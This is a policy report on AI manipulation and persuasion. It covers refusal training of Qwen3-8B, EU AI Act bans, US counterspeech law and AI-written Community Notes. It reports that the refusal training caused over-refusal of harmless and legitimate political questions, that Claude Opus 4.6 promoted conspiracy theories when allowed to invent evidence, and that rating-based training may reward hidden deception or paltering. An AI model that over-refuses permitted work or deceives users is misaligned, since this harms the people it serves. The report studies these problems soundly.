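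Google has developed new tests of manipulation that include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes measuring both efficacy, or how well a model changes minds and behaviour, and propensity, or how readily it uses manipulative tactics. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a model explicitly told to steer them, a model given no such instruction, or a comparison without AI. Afterwards, they measure participants' attitudes and behaviour. A model that manipulates without instructions needs better training, while one that does so only on request might need a refusal rule. However, Google decides what the results mean, and a review of the April update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises its reliance on internal judgment with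 little outside accountability.

The framework also relies partly on counterspeech. Google recommends only moderate security against theft of a highly manipulative model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and "social defenses" could work against large-scale misuse. This resembles Brandeis's reasoning and has the same weakness just before an election, when there may be too little time to respond.

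In September 2025, Anthropic replaced its usage policy's ban on all lobbying and campaign content with narrower bans on voter targeting and deceptive political uses, after users complained that the old rule also blocked policy research and civic education. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which asks the model not to deceive or manipulate the people it talks with. But Claude Opus 4.6 usually promoted conspiracy theories when its instructions let it invent evidence, so a model does not always follow its written rules.

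### Training a model to refuse only manipulation

Anthropic's old policy shows the cost of restricting a whole topic. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried to train a narrower boundary into Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They wanted it to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion, but to answer factual questions about the same election, as a civics tutor must. The basic method had four steps:

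1. The researchers generated about 40,000 harmful political requests. They worked down from broad topics to specific aims, and varied the length, the style and the kind of person asking.
2. They gave each request to Qwen3-8B with an added instruction to refuse, so that the model wrote the refusal in its own words. A second model, WildGuard, checked that the reply really was a refusal.
3. One attempt per request left 19.88 per cent without a usable refusal. These may be the hardest cases, so the researchers did not discard them. They tried again with progressively stronger instructions until only 79 requests, or 0.20 per cent, were left.
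4. They then trained the model to give these refusals without the added instruction.

After this training, Qwen3-8B refused 84.75 per cent of harmful political requests in a test set, up from 9.47 per cent. It also became safer on subjects that the training had not covered, as the average share of unsafe replies on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.26 to 0.14 per cent.

But the model had mostly learned to refuse anything that looked dangerous. The researchers also tested it on 250 questions from the XSTest benchmark that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to "kill" a computer program. It refused 2 per cent of them before training and 74 per cent afterwards. The near-perfect safety score therefore means little, since a model that refused every request would score even better.

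The researchers reduced this over-refusal by adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data. For these examples, they used a different training rule, which penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's predictions for each next word differ from the old model's. In one comparison, the trained model refused 15.2 per cent of the XSTest questions when another model had written the helpful answers, but only 5.2 per cent when Qwen3-8B had written them itself. The second version gave slightly more unsafe replies.

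Another remedy targeted the boundary between harmful and legitimate political requests. The researchers wrote pairs of requests on the same subject, one of each kind. One request might ask for a message that exploits older voters' fear of losing their pensions, and the other for a summary of each party's pension policy. They added about 5,000 of the legitimate requests to the training data, then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs.

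| Type of request | Refused without the added data | Refused with the added data |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful | 91.88% | 87.72% |

On this test, the improved model wrongly refused about 443 fewer legitimate requests and wrongly answered about 64 more harmful ones. That is a good trade-off for most purposes, but the test contains equal numbers of legitimate and harmful requests. If only 1 in 100 requests near the boundary were harmful, then out of 100,000 such requests the model would refuse about 877 harmful ones and 4,118 legitimate ones, so more than four in five refusals would be mistakes. Questions far from the boundary should cause fewer errors, but even a low rate of wrongful refusals can affect many people when misuse is rare.

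The results come mainly from one small model and one training configuration. The researchers used WildGuard both to select the refusals for training and to judge refusals in the tests, so any bias it has could affect both. Each test used a single message, whereas the persuasion experiments used conversations, in which someone could start with a factual question and move gradually towards manipulation. The researchers also did not measure whether the trained model persuaded people any less.

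### Training a model to resist persuasion

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, propose training models to keep their opinions when another AI tries to persuade them. This mitigation does not limit persuasive output. The researchers, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, used GPT-4o to add reasoning and personality descriptions to 9,566 records of human behaviour, showing how different people resist persuasion. They first trained models to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which models practised and received the highest scores for keeping their opinions.

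After training, a small version of Qwen-2.5 shifted its opinion by an average of 1.34 against eight AI persuaders, down from 3.56. The researchers report this as a 62.36 per cent reduction, but the eight results they list for the untrained model average 3.33, which would make it about 60 per cent. For a larger version, the shift fell by 48.94 per cent. The training did not reduce the models' scores on tests of coding and scientific knowledge.

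This training could help where AI agents negotiate or make decisions for people, and it might make a model harder to talk out of a refusal, although the researchers did not test that. It would not protect a person talking with a manipulative chatbot. It also rewards a model for keeping strong opinions, even when the other side has the better argument. A chatbot trained this way might therefore resist correction as well as manipulation, which would be a problem if it were used for fact-checking.

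### Who decides what is true or manipulative

López-Ávila and colleagues describe the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information as a choice for whoever deploys the model, not an objective fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence assessment guided by more than 100 experts, finds a similar problem with truthfulness. Developers have to define truth to train a model to be truthful, and monitoring a model for manipulation requires a definition of manipulation, though researchers disagree about where it begins.

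Truth is much easier to define for the date of an election than for a question like the origin of COVID-19. A developer that trained its model to treat the laboratory hypothesis as false would be claiming the infallibility that Mill objected to, and would do so in every conversation on the subject. A better rule would require the model to describe the evidence and its uncertainty accurately, though someone would still have to judge whether it had done so.

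The truth constraint on GPT-4o instructed the model to be accurate but didn't give it a list of approved facts. This works when the model's knowledge is good, as it mostly is for old conspiracy theories. But what the model treats as accurate depends on its data and training, so the developer still influences what counts as true, though less visibly than with a list.

Bengio and colleagues say that training for truth can also backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect. If human raters mark down every false statement they notice, a model can improve its score either by becoming honest or by misleading people in ways the raters miss, such as leaving out an inconvenient fact. The raters can't tell the two apart, so training may encourage both. More careful rating would help with ordinary falsehoods but less with paltering, which misleads people through true statements. The GPT-4o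 experiment doesn't show how serious this risk is, because the researchers instructed the model rather than retraining it.

A developer could instead train a model to support users' autonomy or wellbeing. The developer would then have to choose between what users want in the moment, such as another hour with a companion chatbot, and what they would want after thinking about it. Overriding users' immediate wants for the sake of their considered ones could itself become a form of manipulation.

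Bengio and colleagues also warn that measures against manipulation are likely to limit useful applications in education, emotional support and commerce. A model that refused to change anyone's mind would be useless for debunking, for example. The loss might be small if the model could still give information, since in *Just the Facts* an instruction to inform worked as well as one to persuade.

### Open-weight models and default behaviour

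Even a well-drawn rule applies only to people who use a model that has it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone can download these open-weight models. The developers can't ban people who run them on their own computers, and Google notes that access to the weights may allow people to remove any safeguards. This can be simple. López-Ávila and colleagues stored the refusal training in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and during training they recovered the original model's behaviour by switching the adapter off. People also find ways around refusals in models they can't modify.

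The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, but that delay offers little protection against persuasion. A political campaign or foreign government doesn't need the newest model to have a persuasive chatbot, as the *Science* experiments with the small Llama model showed.

Open models are also widely used. Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, showing that open models processed about a third of the service's text in late 2025. OpenRouter's customers choose their models deliberately, so the share is probably lower among people who open a chatbot app.

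Google acknowledges that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. When it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it considers whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already available, because its own release would then add little risk. That is reasonable for one release, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful developer would determine how safe all the others' models had to be.

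A truthfulness rule is still useful when unrestricted models exist elsewhere, because most people use a chatbot as its developer set it up. Bengio and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at 700 million a week, and few of them are likely to have compared refusal policies or to be looking for a model that will deceive them. These users can be harmed even when no propagandist is involved. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which products designed to keep people engaged fostered dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs.

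A propagandist with an open model also needs an audience. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. That figure is weak evidence about private conversations, but those are also the hardest for an outsider to start. The largest chatbots already have an audience, so their default behaviour probably matters more than what a less popular model will do.

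Refusals are therefore a weak defence against organised influence operations, which can switch models, but they are more useful against casual misuse. Truthfulness rules are easier to justify because they protect people who never asked for persuasion. But because defaults matter so much, mistakes in them do more harm. A voter whose ordinary question about an election is refused may give up, while someone planning a deceptive campaign has a reason to download another model. For this reason, López-Ávila and colleagues want these policies to be transparent and accountable, so that people can see where a developer has drawn the line and object to it.

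## Legal bans on manipulative and deceptive AI content

A statute covers every company in its territory, while a developer's refusal policy covers only its own models and can be rewritten at any time. But legislators have to define deception clearly enough for a court to apply the definition. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people if significant harm is likely, even if a correction would have been enough to prevent it. American judges consider whether a correction would be enough, because the First Amendment usually lets the government restrict political speech only when nothing milder would work.

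### What the EU prohibits

The EU's ban on harmful manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, has applied since February 2025. It has four conditions, and a regulator must establish all of them:

1. Someone placed an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques had the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and so led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
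4. The distorted behaviour caused significant harm to those people or to others, or was reasonably likely to.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets these conditions in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Subliminal techniques, such as images flashed too quickly to register, work without people noticing them. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. A technique can be manipulative even if nobody intended it to be. The Commission notes that a model may learn to manipulate because training on human feedback rewards it, which is similar to what *Machine Bullshit* found with paltering.

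The ban does not usually cover a chatbot that simply gets a fact wrong. The Commission says incidental errors may not count as deceptive techniques, particularly if the provider has warned users about them and built in safeguards. This leniency is less certain in sensitive areas such as health, education and elections.

Ordinary persuasion is also lawful. The Commission describes a persuader as someone who is open about their aim, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to judge it for themselves. Persuaders may appeal to emotion as well as reason, and advertising is not manipulative in itself. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish persuasion from manipulation in a similar way, but Article 5 also requires significant harm. For example, the Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because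 the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefits outweigh it. By the same reasoning, Article 5 would probably allow a chatbot to manipulate someone out of a false belief about vaccines.

A companion rule, Article 5(1)(b), bans AI systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It does not cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, but a system that exploited lonely people could still fall under the general ban.

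### Applying the ban to a false vaccine claim

Suppose a company that sells herbal remedies runs a chatbot for parents. The company has instructed it to argue that the measles vaccine causes autism, which is false, and to invent studies if necessary. Some parents who talk with it decide against the vaccine.

The first two conditions are easy to establish because the company is using an AI system and its instructions show that the system was meant to deceive. The Commission suggests interpreting the ban in line with EU consumer law, under which the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead, depending on its presentation. The Act may therefore apply even if the company misleads people using only true statements (paltering), which a rule requiring each claim to be true would not prevent.

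Significant harm is not hard to show in this case. Measles can be fatal, and harm to other people counts, including harm to children who catch the disease from an unvaccinated child. The Commission also weighs how many people are affected, whether the harm is reversible and how vulnerable the victims are.

The third condition is the hardest to prove, because the regulator has to show that the chatbot led parents to decisions they would not otherwise have made. Suppose that 1,000 parents talk to the chatbot and 120 refuse the vaccine, of whom 100 would have refused anyway. The chatbot caused 20 refusals, but the regulator could not tell from the company's records which 20, or even whether there were any. Many of the parents probably tried the chatbot because they already had doubts, and a product already on the market has no control group to compare them with.

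Experiments on belief provide only part of the missing evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues showed that an AI can raise undecided people's belief in a conspiracy theory, but they did not measure medical decisions, and a parent can become more suspicious of a vaccine and still have their child vaccinated.

The Commission's reading of the Act makes the regulator's task somewhat easier. The regulator needs to show only that the distortion is likely, and can usually judge this by its effect on an average member of the targeted group. Existing scientific knowledge counts as evidence, so a regulator could presumably commission a randomised experiment with the same chatbot. But the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines. It excludes "minor" influence without saying how large an effect has to be. A company whose chatbot shifted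 parents' beliefs by a few points would have a fair chance of arguing that its influence was minor.

Harm from a false claim about a politician would also be hard to prove. The main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. It accepts that damage to society can add to these, but a voter deceived about a candidate's record has not obviously suffered any of the four. Article 5 therefore fits dangerous health advice and financial scams better than the political persuasion that most experiments have studied. A separate EU regulation on political advertising requires advertisers to disclose that an advertisement is political and to get people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them online.

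### Disclosure duties and enforcement

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure instead of banning anything, so it amounts to compulsory counterspeech. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) summarises the duties. Companies that provide chatbots must design them to tell users they are talking to an AI, and companies whose systems generate content must mark it in a way that software can detect. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes (realistic but fake images, audio or video). They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

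The bans and the disclosure duties have different dates and maximum fines. The table draws on the Commission's guidelines and announcements, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), and Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). For a company, each maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts.

| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and deception | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
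| Disclosure of chatbots, deepfakes and some AI-generated text | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |

Telling people that they are talking to an AI protects them from impersonation but probably does little to protect them from persuasion, since Lin and colleagues' chatbots swayed voters who knew what the AI was trying to do. The Commission accepts that a deceptive system may distort people's behaviour despite a notice, in which case Article 5 could still apply. The exemption for reviewed text also leaves a considerable gap, since a propagandist who reads and approves every article before publishing it may not have to label any.

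The ban on manipulation took effect in February 2025, but according to the Commission, its own enforcement powers and those of national authorities began in August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that on 1 September the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies, about safety, security and copyright. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in telemarketing. No authority appears to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5(1)(a), so companies do not yet know how much proof a regulator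 will demand.

### Why American courts ask about counterspeech

In 1927, Justice Brandeis treated more speech as the normal remedy for falsehood. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court considered whether the government could punish a lie simply because it was a lie. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration. The federal Stolen Valor Act made his claim a crime.

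The court struck down the law by six votes to three. Four of the six justices said the government had not shown why counterspeech would be insufficient. People had already ridiculed Alvarez publicly, and a government database of medal holders would let anyone expose a similar lie. The other two justices in the majority applied a less demanding test, but they also thought a narrower law, combined with better public information, would probably work. The decision gives strong support to counterspeech, but a majority of the justices did not agree on which test to apply.

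Courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to laws that restrict political speech because of its content. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way of doing so. Counterspeech matters to the second requirement because a ban restricts speech unnecessarily if a correction would protect voters equally well. The state therefore has to show that the alternatives would fail, not just that a ban would be easier.

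Fraud and defamation are long-standing exceptions to this protection, but they generally require that someone relied on the lie or suffered real harm from it. A company whose chatbot cheats customers out of their savings could therefore face penalties in both the United States and Europe. An operator whose chatbot spreads political falsehoods is much harder to punish in the United States, even if the operator knows they are false.

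### California's election deepfake laws

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal, and signed two bills on election deepfakes that September. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say in their case history, *Kohls v. Bonta*, that they sued within minutes.

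The first law, AB 2839, covered audio, images and video that a reasonable person would mistake for a real recording. It applied to fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election result. Almost anyone who received such a fake could sue over it. The law allowed satire if it carried a disclaimer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), political videos had to display this disclaimer continuously, in text as large as the largest in the advertisement.

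Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked the law in October 2024, writing in *Kohls v. Bonta* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024) that counterspeech was a less restrictive alternative to prohibiting Kohls's videos, however offensive they might be. His final ruling in August 2025, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), examined the alternatives in more detail.

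Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, and that deepfakes threatened it. He mentioned the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a fake Joe Biden told people not to vote. But the law failed the second step because California had several milder options:

- People could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement.
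- The state could limit the law to speech that actually caused voter interference, coercion or intimidation.
- It could target only provable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote.
- It could let only the candidates who had been harmed sue.
- It could encourage fact-checking and counterspeech, or pay for public education about AI.

The experts disagreed about whether counterspeech would work. California's expert said deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes and to Grok, a chatbot that X users can ask about posts, as scalable tools already in use. Mendez concluded that California had provided no substantial evidence that such alternatives were unworkable or ineffective.

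The evidence the judge quoted shows that people have adopted these tools, not that the tools undo the effect of a deepfake, so the ruling does not establish that counterspeech works as well as a ban. California lost this point because it had the burden of proof. A later case could turn out differently if a state brought good evidence of how much false belief remains after a correction and how soon the correction's effect fades.

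Better evidence alone would not have saved AB 2839. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which Mendez considered viewpoint discrimination. He also found it too vague, because the state's lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video. Mendez wrote that requiring a disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke", and the disclaimer would often have filled the whole screen.

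His reasoning also depended on Kohls's videos being public, which meant anybody could reply to them. AB 2839 did not cover text, so a chatbot could have typed the same falsehoods to one voter after another without breaking it. A state trying to regulate such private conversations could argue that counterspeech is a poor alternative when no critic knows what the chatbot said. The law would still have to be clear and neutral between viewpoints, and monitoring private conversations would raise other objections.

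The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that the state defended the law by arguing that these deepfakes were unprotected lies that caused "specific tangible harms". The court ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and Kohls's side filed a brief on AB 2655 in March 2026. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

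### State laws at the 2026 midterms

Mendez's final order stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls and the other named plaintiffs. It does not formally protect anyone else, although a new defendant could rely on the same arguments.

Most other states with election deepfake laws required disclosure rather than banning the content. The Los Angeles Times reported in October 2024 that 20 states had laws that relied on labelling AI-manipulated advertisements. In *The AI Election Panic*, Calvet-Bademunt (2025) counted three states that banned certain election deepfakes as of March 2025 (California, Minnesota and Texas) and three more that were considering a ban. The number of laws in force may well have changed by the November 2026 midterms.

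Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, describes an election with no federal rules on AI and no consensus among the states. A national campaign could therefore run the same AI-made advertisement lawfully in one state, have to label it in another, and risk a lawsuit in a third.

### Overbroad laws and unequal audiences

Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at The Future of Free Speech, argues that exaggerated fears about AI led to bad laws. Before the 2024 elections, news outlets and politicians warned of a wave of deepfakes that would mislead voters. Afterwards, the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed results in the UK, France, the EU or the United States. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analysed 78 recorded cases of AI use in elections and found that half were not deceptive. The deceptive ones mostly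 reached people already inclined to believe them, and ordinary editing software could have produced similar fakes cheaply.

The laws used terms that could cover much of normal politics. Minnesota made it a crime to spread a deepfake before an election with intent to "injure" a candidate or "influence" the result. Most campaign advertisements are meant to do one or the other, and such laws often have no exception for satire. The AI Act requires developers of powerful models to reduce risks to "society as a whole", and Calvet-Bademunt worries that a regulator could use this requirement against lawful criticism of a government.

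The evidence from 2024 is a good reason to doubt the predictions about deepfakes, but it is less informative about conversational AI. The chatbot experiments found large effects on some policy questions, and private conversations, unlike viral videos, leave no public record for researchers to count. Calvet-Bademunt concedes that researchers lacked data, that local elections might be different, and that the conclusions may need revising as the technology changes.

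The opposite worry is that counterspeech mainly protects people who already have an audience. Torek (2024), in *Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris, AI Falsehoods and the Limits of Counterspeech*, argues this using an example unusually favourable to counterspeech. In August 2024, Donald Trump shared AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift and her fans, with text falsely claiming that Swift had endorsed him. Swift, who had 284 million Instagram followers, corrected this the next month by endorsing Harris, and wrote that the simplest way to fight misinformation is with the truth. Torek, a lawyer, points out that an ordinary person targeted by a deepfake has no comparable way to answer it.

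The case for counterspeech is much weaker when victims can't reach a large audience, a problem that *Kohls v. Bonta* barely tested. The parodies in that case were of Harris, Newsom and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who can all get a denial into the news. California's AB 2839 also covered fakes of election officials, and a county clerk's denial may reach far fewer people than a viral video. Corrections on the false post itself would help, because they don't depend on how many followers the victim has.

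Some deepfakes do harm that the victim can't undo by correcting the record, even with a large audience. Earlier in 2024, for example, people spread AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift. Such an image can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows that it is fake. This makes the EU's December 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes easier to defend than a ban on political ones.

Torek and Calvet-Bademunt agree that one remedy is to make more use of existing law. Torek thinks that Swift might have won a claim for "false light", meaning publicity that gives a misleading impression of someone. Calvet-Bademunt mentions defamation and fraud. These claims mostly do not restrict satire and ordinary argument, but they favour people who can afford a lawyer, and a judgment after the election cannot help the voters who were deceived.

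### Whether these laws reduce deception

The limited effect of deepfakes in 2024 does not show that the laws worked. Calvet-Bademunt notes that the AI Act was not yet in effect, and that the US federal government and many states had no relevant rules. But 19 states did have laws on AI in political campaigns by September 2024, so researchers could in principle compare those states with the rest.

Such a comparison would be difficult. Videos cross state borders, so a law in one state may affect what people see in another, or fail because the fakes come from elsewhere. States that pass these laws may also differ from the rest in other ways. Deceptive cases seem to be rare. If only half of Kapoor and Narayanan's 78 cases were deceptive, about 39 remain, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. And a count of deepfakes would miss the satire that people decided not to publish, which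 is the main harm that critics of these laws expect.

It is also too early to judge Article 50, since its marking rule for older systems has applied only since 2 December 2026. Marks and labels may stop careless deception more than deliberate deception, because people who want to deceive can remove them or use a tool that doesn't add them. In an American court, uncertainty about a law's benefits counts against the law, because the state has to justify restricting speech. The EU's bans and disclosure duties apply unless a court strikes them down, so uncertainty there mostly counts against challengers.

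## AI notes, chatbot replies and removal on social media

The plaintiffs' expert in *Kohls v. Bonta* pointed to Community Notes and the chatbot Grok as counterspeech that already works at scale. Both run on X, formerly Twitter, and leave public records, so researchers can measure how often and how quickly they answer doubtful posts. AI now writes many of the notes that appear under posts, and Grok replies in public when a user asks whether a post is true.

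### How a note gets under a post

A Community Note begins when a volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short explanation, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then classes it as helpful, not helpful or needing more ratings, and X shows it to everyone only if it is classed as helpful.

The algorithm does not simply count votes, because a large group on one political side could then approve any note it liked. It looks for notes that appeal to people who have usually disagreed about earlier notes, a principle called bridging. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core, which predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

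predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is. The product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note's helpfulness score, *i*ₙ, is the approval that the other terms don't explain.

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, μ is 0.4, all raters are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and *f*ᵤ is −1 for people on the left and +1 for people on the right. If everyone rates a note 1, its lean is 0 and its score is 0.6. If everyone on the left rates it 1 and everyone on the right rates it 0, the best fit is a lean of −0.5 and a score of 0.1. The score would still be 0.1 if nine in ten raters were on the left, even though 90 per cent of the ratings would be favourable.

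A high score shows that people with different views found a note helpful, but it does not guarantee that the note is true. Before AI began writing notes, those with high scores were mostly accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a check of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate.

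A volunteer may write a note confirming that a doubted post is true, but X never displays such notes (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). The system can therefore correct false posts but not mistaken doubts about true ones.

### Where AI writers come in

X has let AI programs propose Community Notes since September 2025, but only people rate them. According to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, a developer's program must first submit 50 trial notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links, and at least 98 per cent must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. A model must also predict, for enough of the notes, that raters will see them as answering the post's claims without adding opinion. None of these checks directly tests whether the notes are true.

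After that, the number of notes the program may submit each day depends on how raters judge its notes. X takes the number of notes it displays, subtracts the number that raters reject, and divides the result by the total number of notes. A program that scores 10 per cent may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20 per cent may submit 500. Programs choose posts from lists that X compiles from users' requests for notes and from questions to Grok.

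X itself runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, which produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those displayed in June 2026. It drafts notes with two Grok models, screens the drafts with several others, and deletes a note within minutes if early ratings suggest it will fail. X displayed 86 per cent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, counting human and AI notes together.

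That growth has concentrated the writing among a few contributors. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. Volunteers still decide which notes appear, but they increasingly choose among drafts from one company's models.

One of the Community Writer's two drafting models also learned from past ratings what people find helpful. Li and colleagues had warned in 2025 that an AI trained to earn high ratings might learn to write notes that are persuasive and seemingly neutral but wrong. Miller and two colleagues from the X paper helped write that warning. The Community Writer has some protection against this, including a model that compares posts containing images or video with screenshots of the cited sources. But the last safeguard is still raters who can't easily check a source.

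### How AI notes compare with human ones

Three studies measured how often X displays AI and human notes, and their results seem to conflict. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes European-style content regulation, covers every note on the platform over seven months. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, made a similar comparison over a later period.

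| Study | Period | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The platform-wide figures overstate the AI writers' advantage over human writers, because the AI writers have passed an entry test and write only about posts that users have already questioned. R Street Institute's human total also includes notes saying that a post is not misleading. These make up 17.6 per cent of human notes, and X can't display them. Leaving them out raises the human rate from 8.9 to about 10.9 per cent, still well below the AI rate.

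Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite bias. X gave their program a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write notes at any time. On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came before the AI ones. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22. The algorithm pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings.

The researchers therefore also looked at individual ratings. Their program used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was justified and, if so, to write it. The program published 1,614 notes, compared with 1,332 by people, and 42,521 volunteers rated these notes 108,169 times. With "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, which averaged 0.79.

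The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Li and Bakker's main model implies that the most right-leaning raters preferred the human notes, though a curve fitted to all raters is only a rough guide to the extremes. The difference between left and right matters because the bridging algorithm rewards approval from both sides. People who rated an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71 per cent of the time. When the ratings differed, they rated the AI note higher 54 per cent of the time.

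To remove the effect of timing, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes scored slightly higher than human ones (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would have been displayed could have been due to chance. The results suggest that this AI wrote notes at least as good as the average volunteer's, with the clearest gains on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated images and videos.

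Raters were more likely to praise AI notes than human-written ones for good sources, and less likely to mark them as biased. They marked both kinds as incorrect about equally often, but were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary (36.6 against 25.7 per cent), often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The R Street Institute found the same weakness across the platform. In one of its examples, a note correctly explained a meme character's origin under a post that was only joking about the character.

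Needless notes take up volunteer raters' scarce time. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 71.5 per cent of AI notes and 79.5 per cent of human notes were awaiting a decision. Among the notes that received a decision, raters approved 88.8 per cent of those by AI and 68.5 per cent of those by humans. R Street Institute projects that X would display about 6,193 more AI notes if volunteers finished rating the 7,040 that had too few ratings. This assumes that those notes are as good as the others. Some may have few ratings because few people see the posts they are attached to, or because they didn't seem worth rating.

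AI writers also vary widely around these averages, so a finding about one may not apply to another. Most of the busiest did well, but raters approved only 31.6 per cent of one program's decided notes and 46.2 per cent of another's. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the quality of AI fact-checking depends heavily on how developers design their bots.

### Notes that people and AI write together

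In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises as volunteers rate them and suggest changes. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions, from the first three months. On average, the feedback led to a final version that raters found more helpful than the first draft. Notes that went through seven or more versions improved most.

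Grok adopted 37.7 per cent of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2 per cent of those that expressed a moral or personal judgment. Nearly half of all suggestions contained neither a link nor a checkable claim, and about one in twenty were objections to using AI for notes at all.

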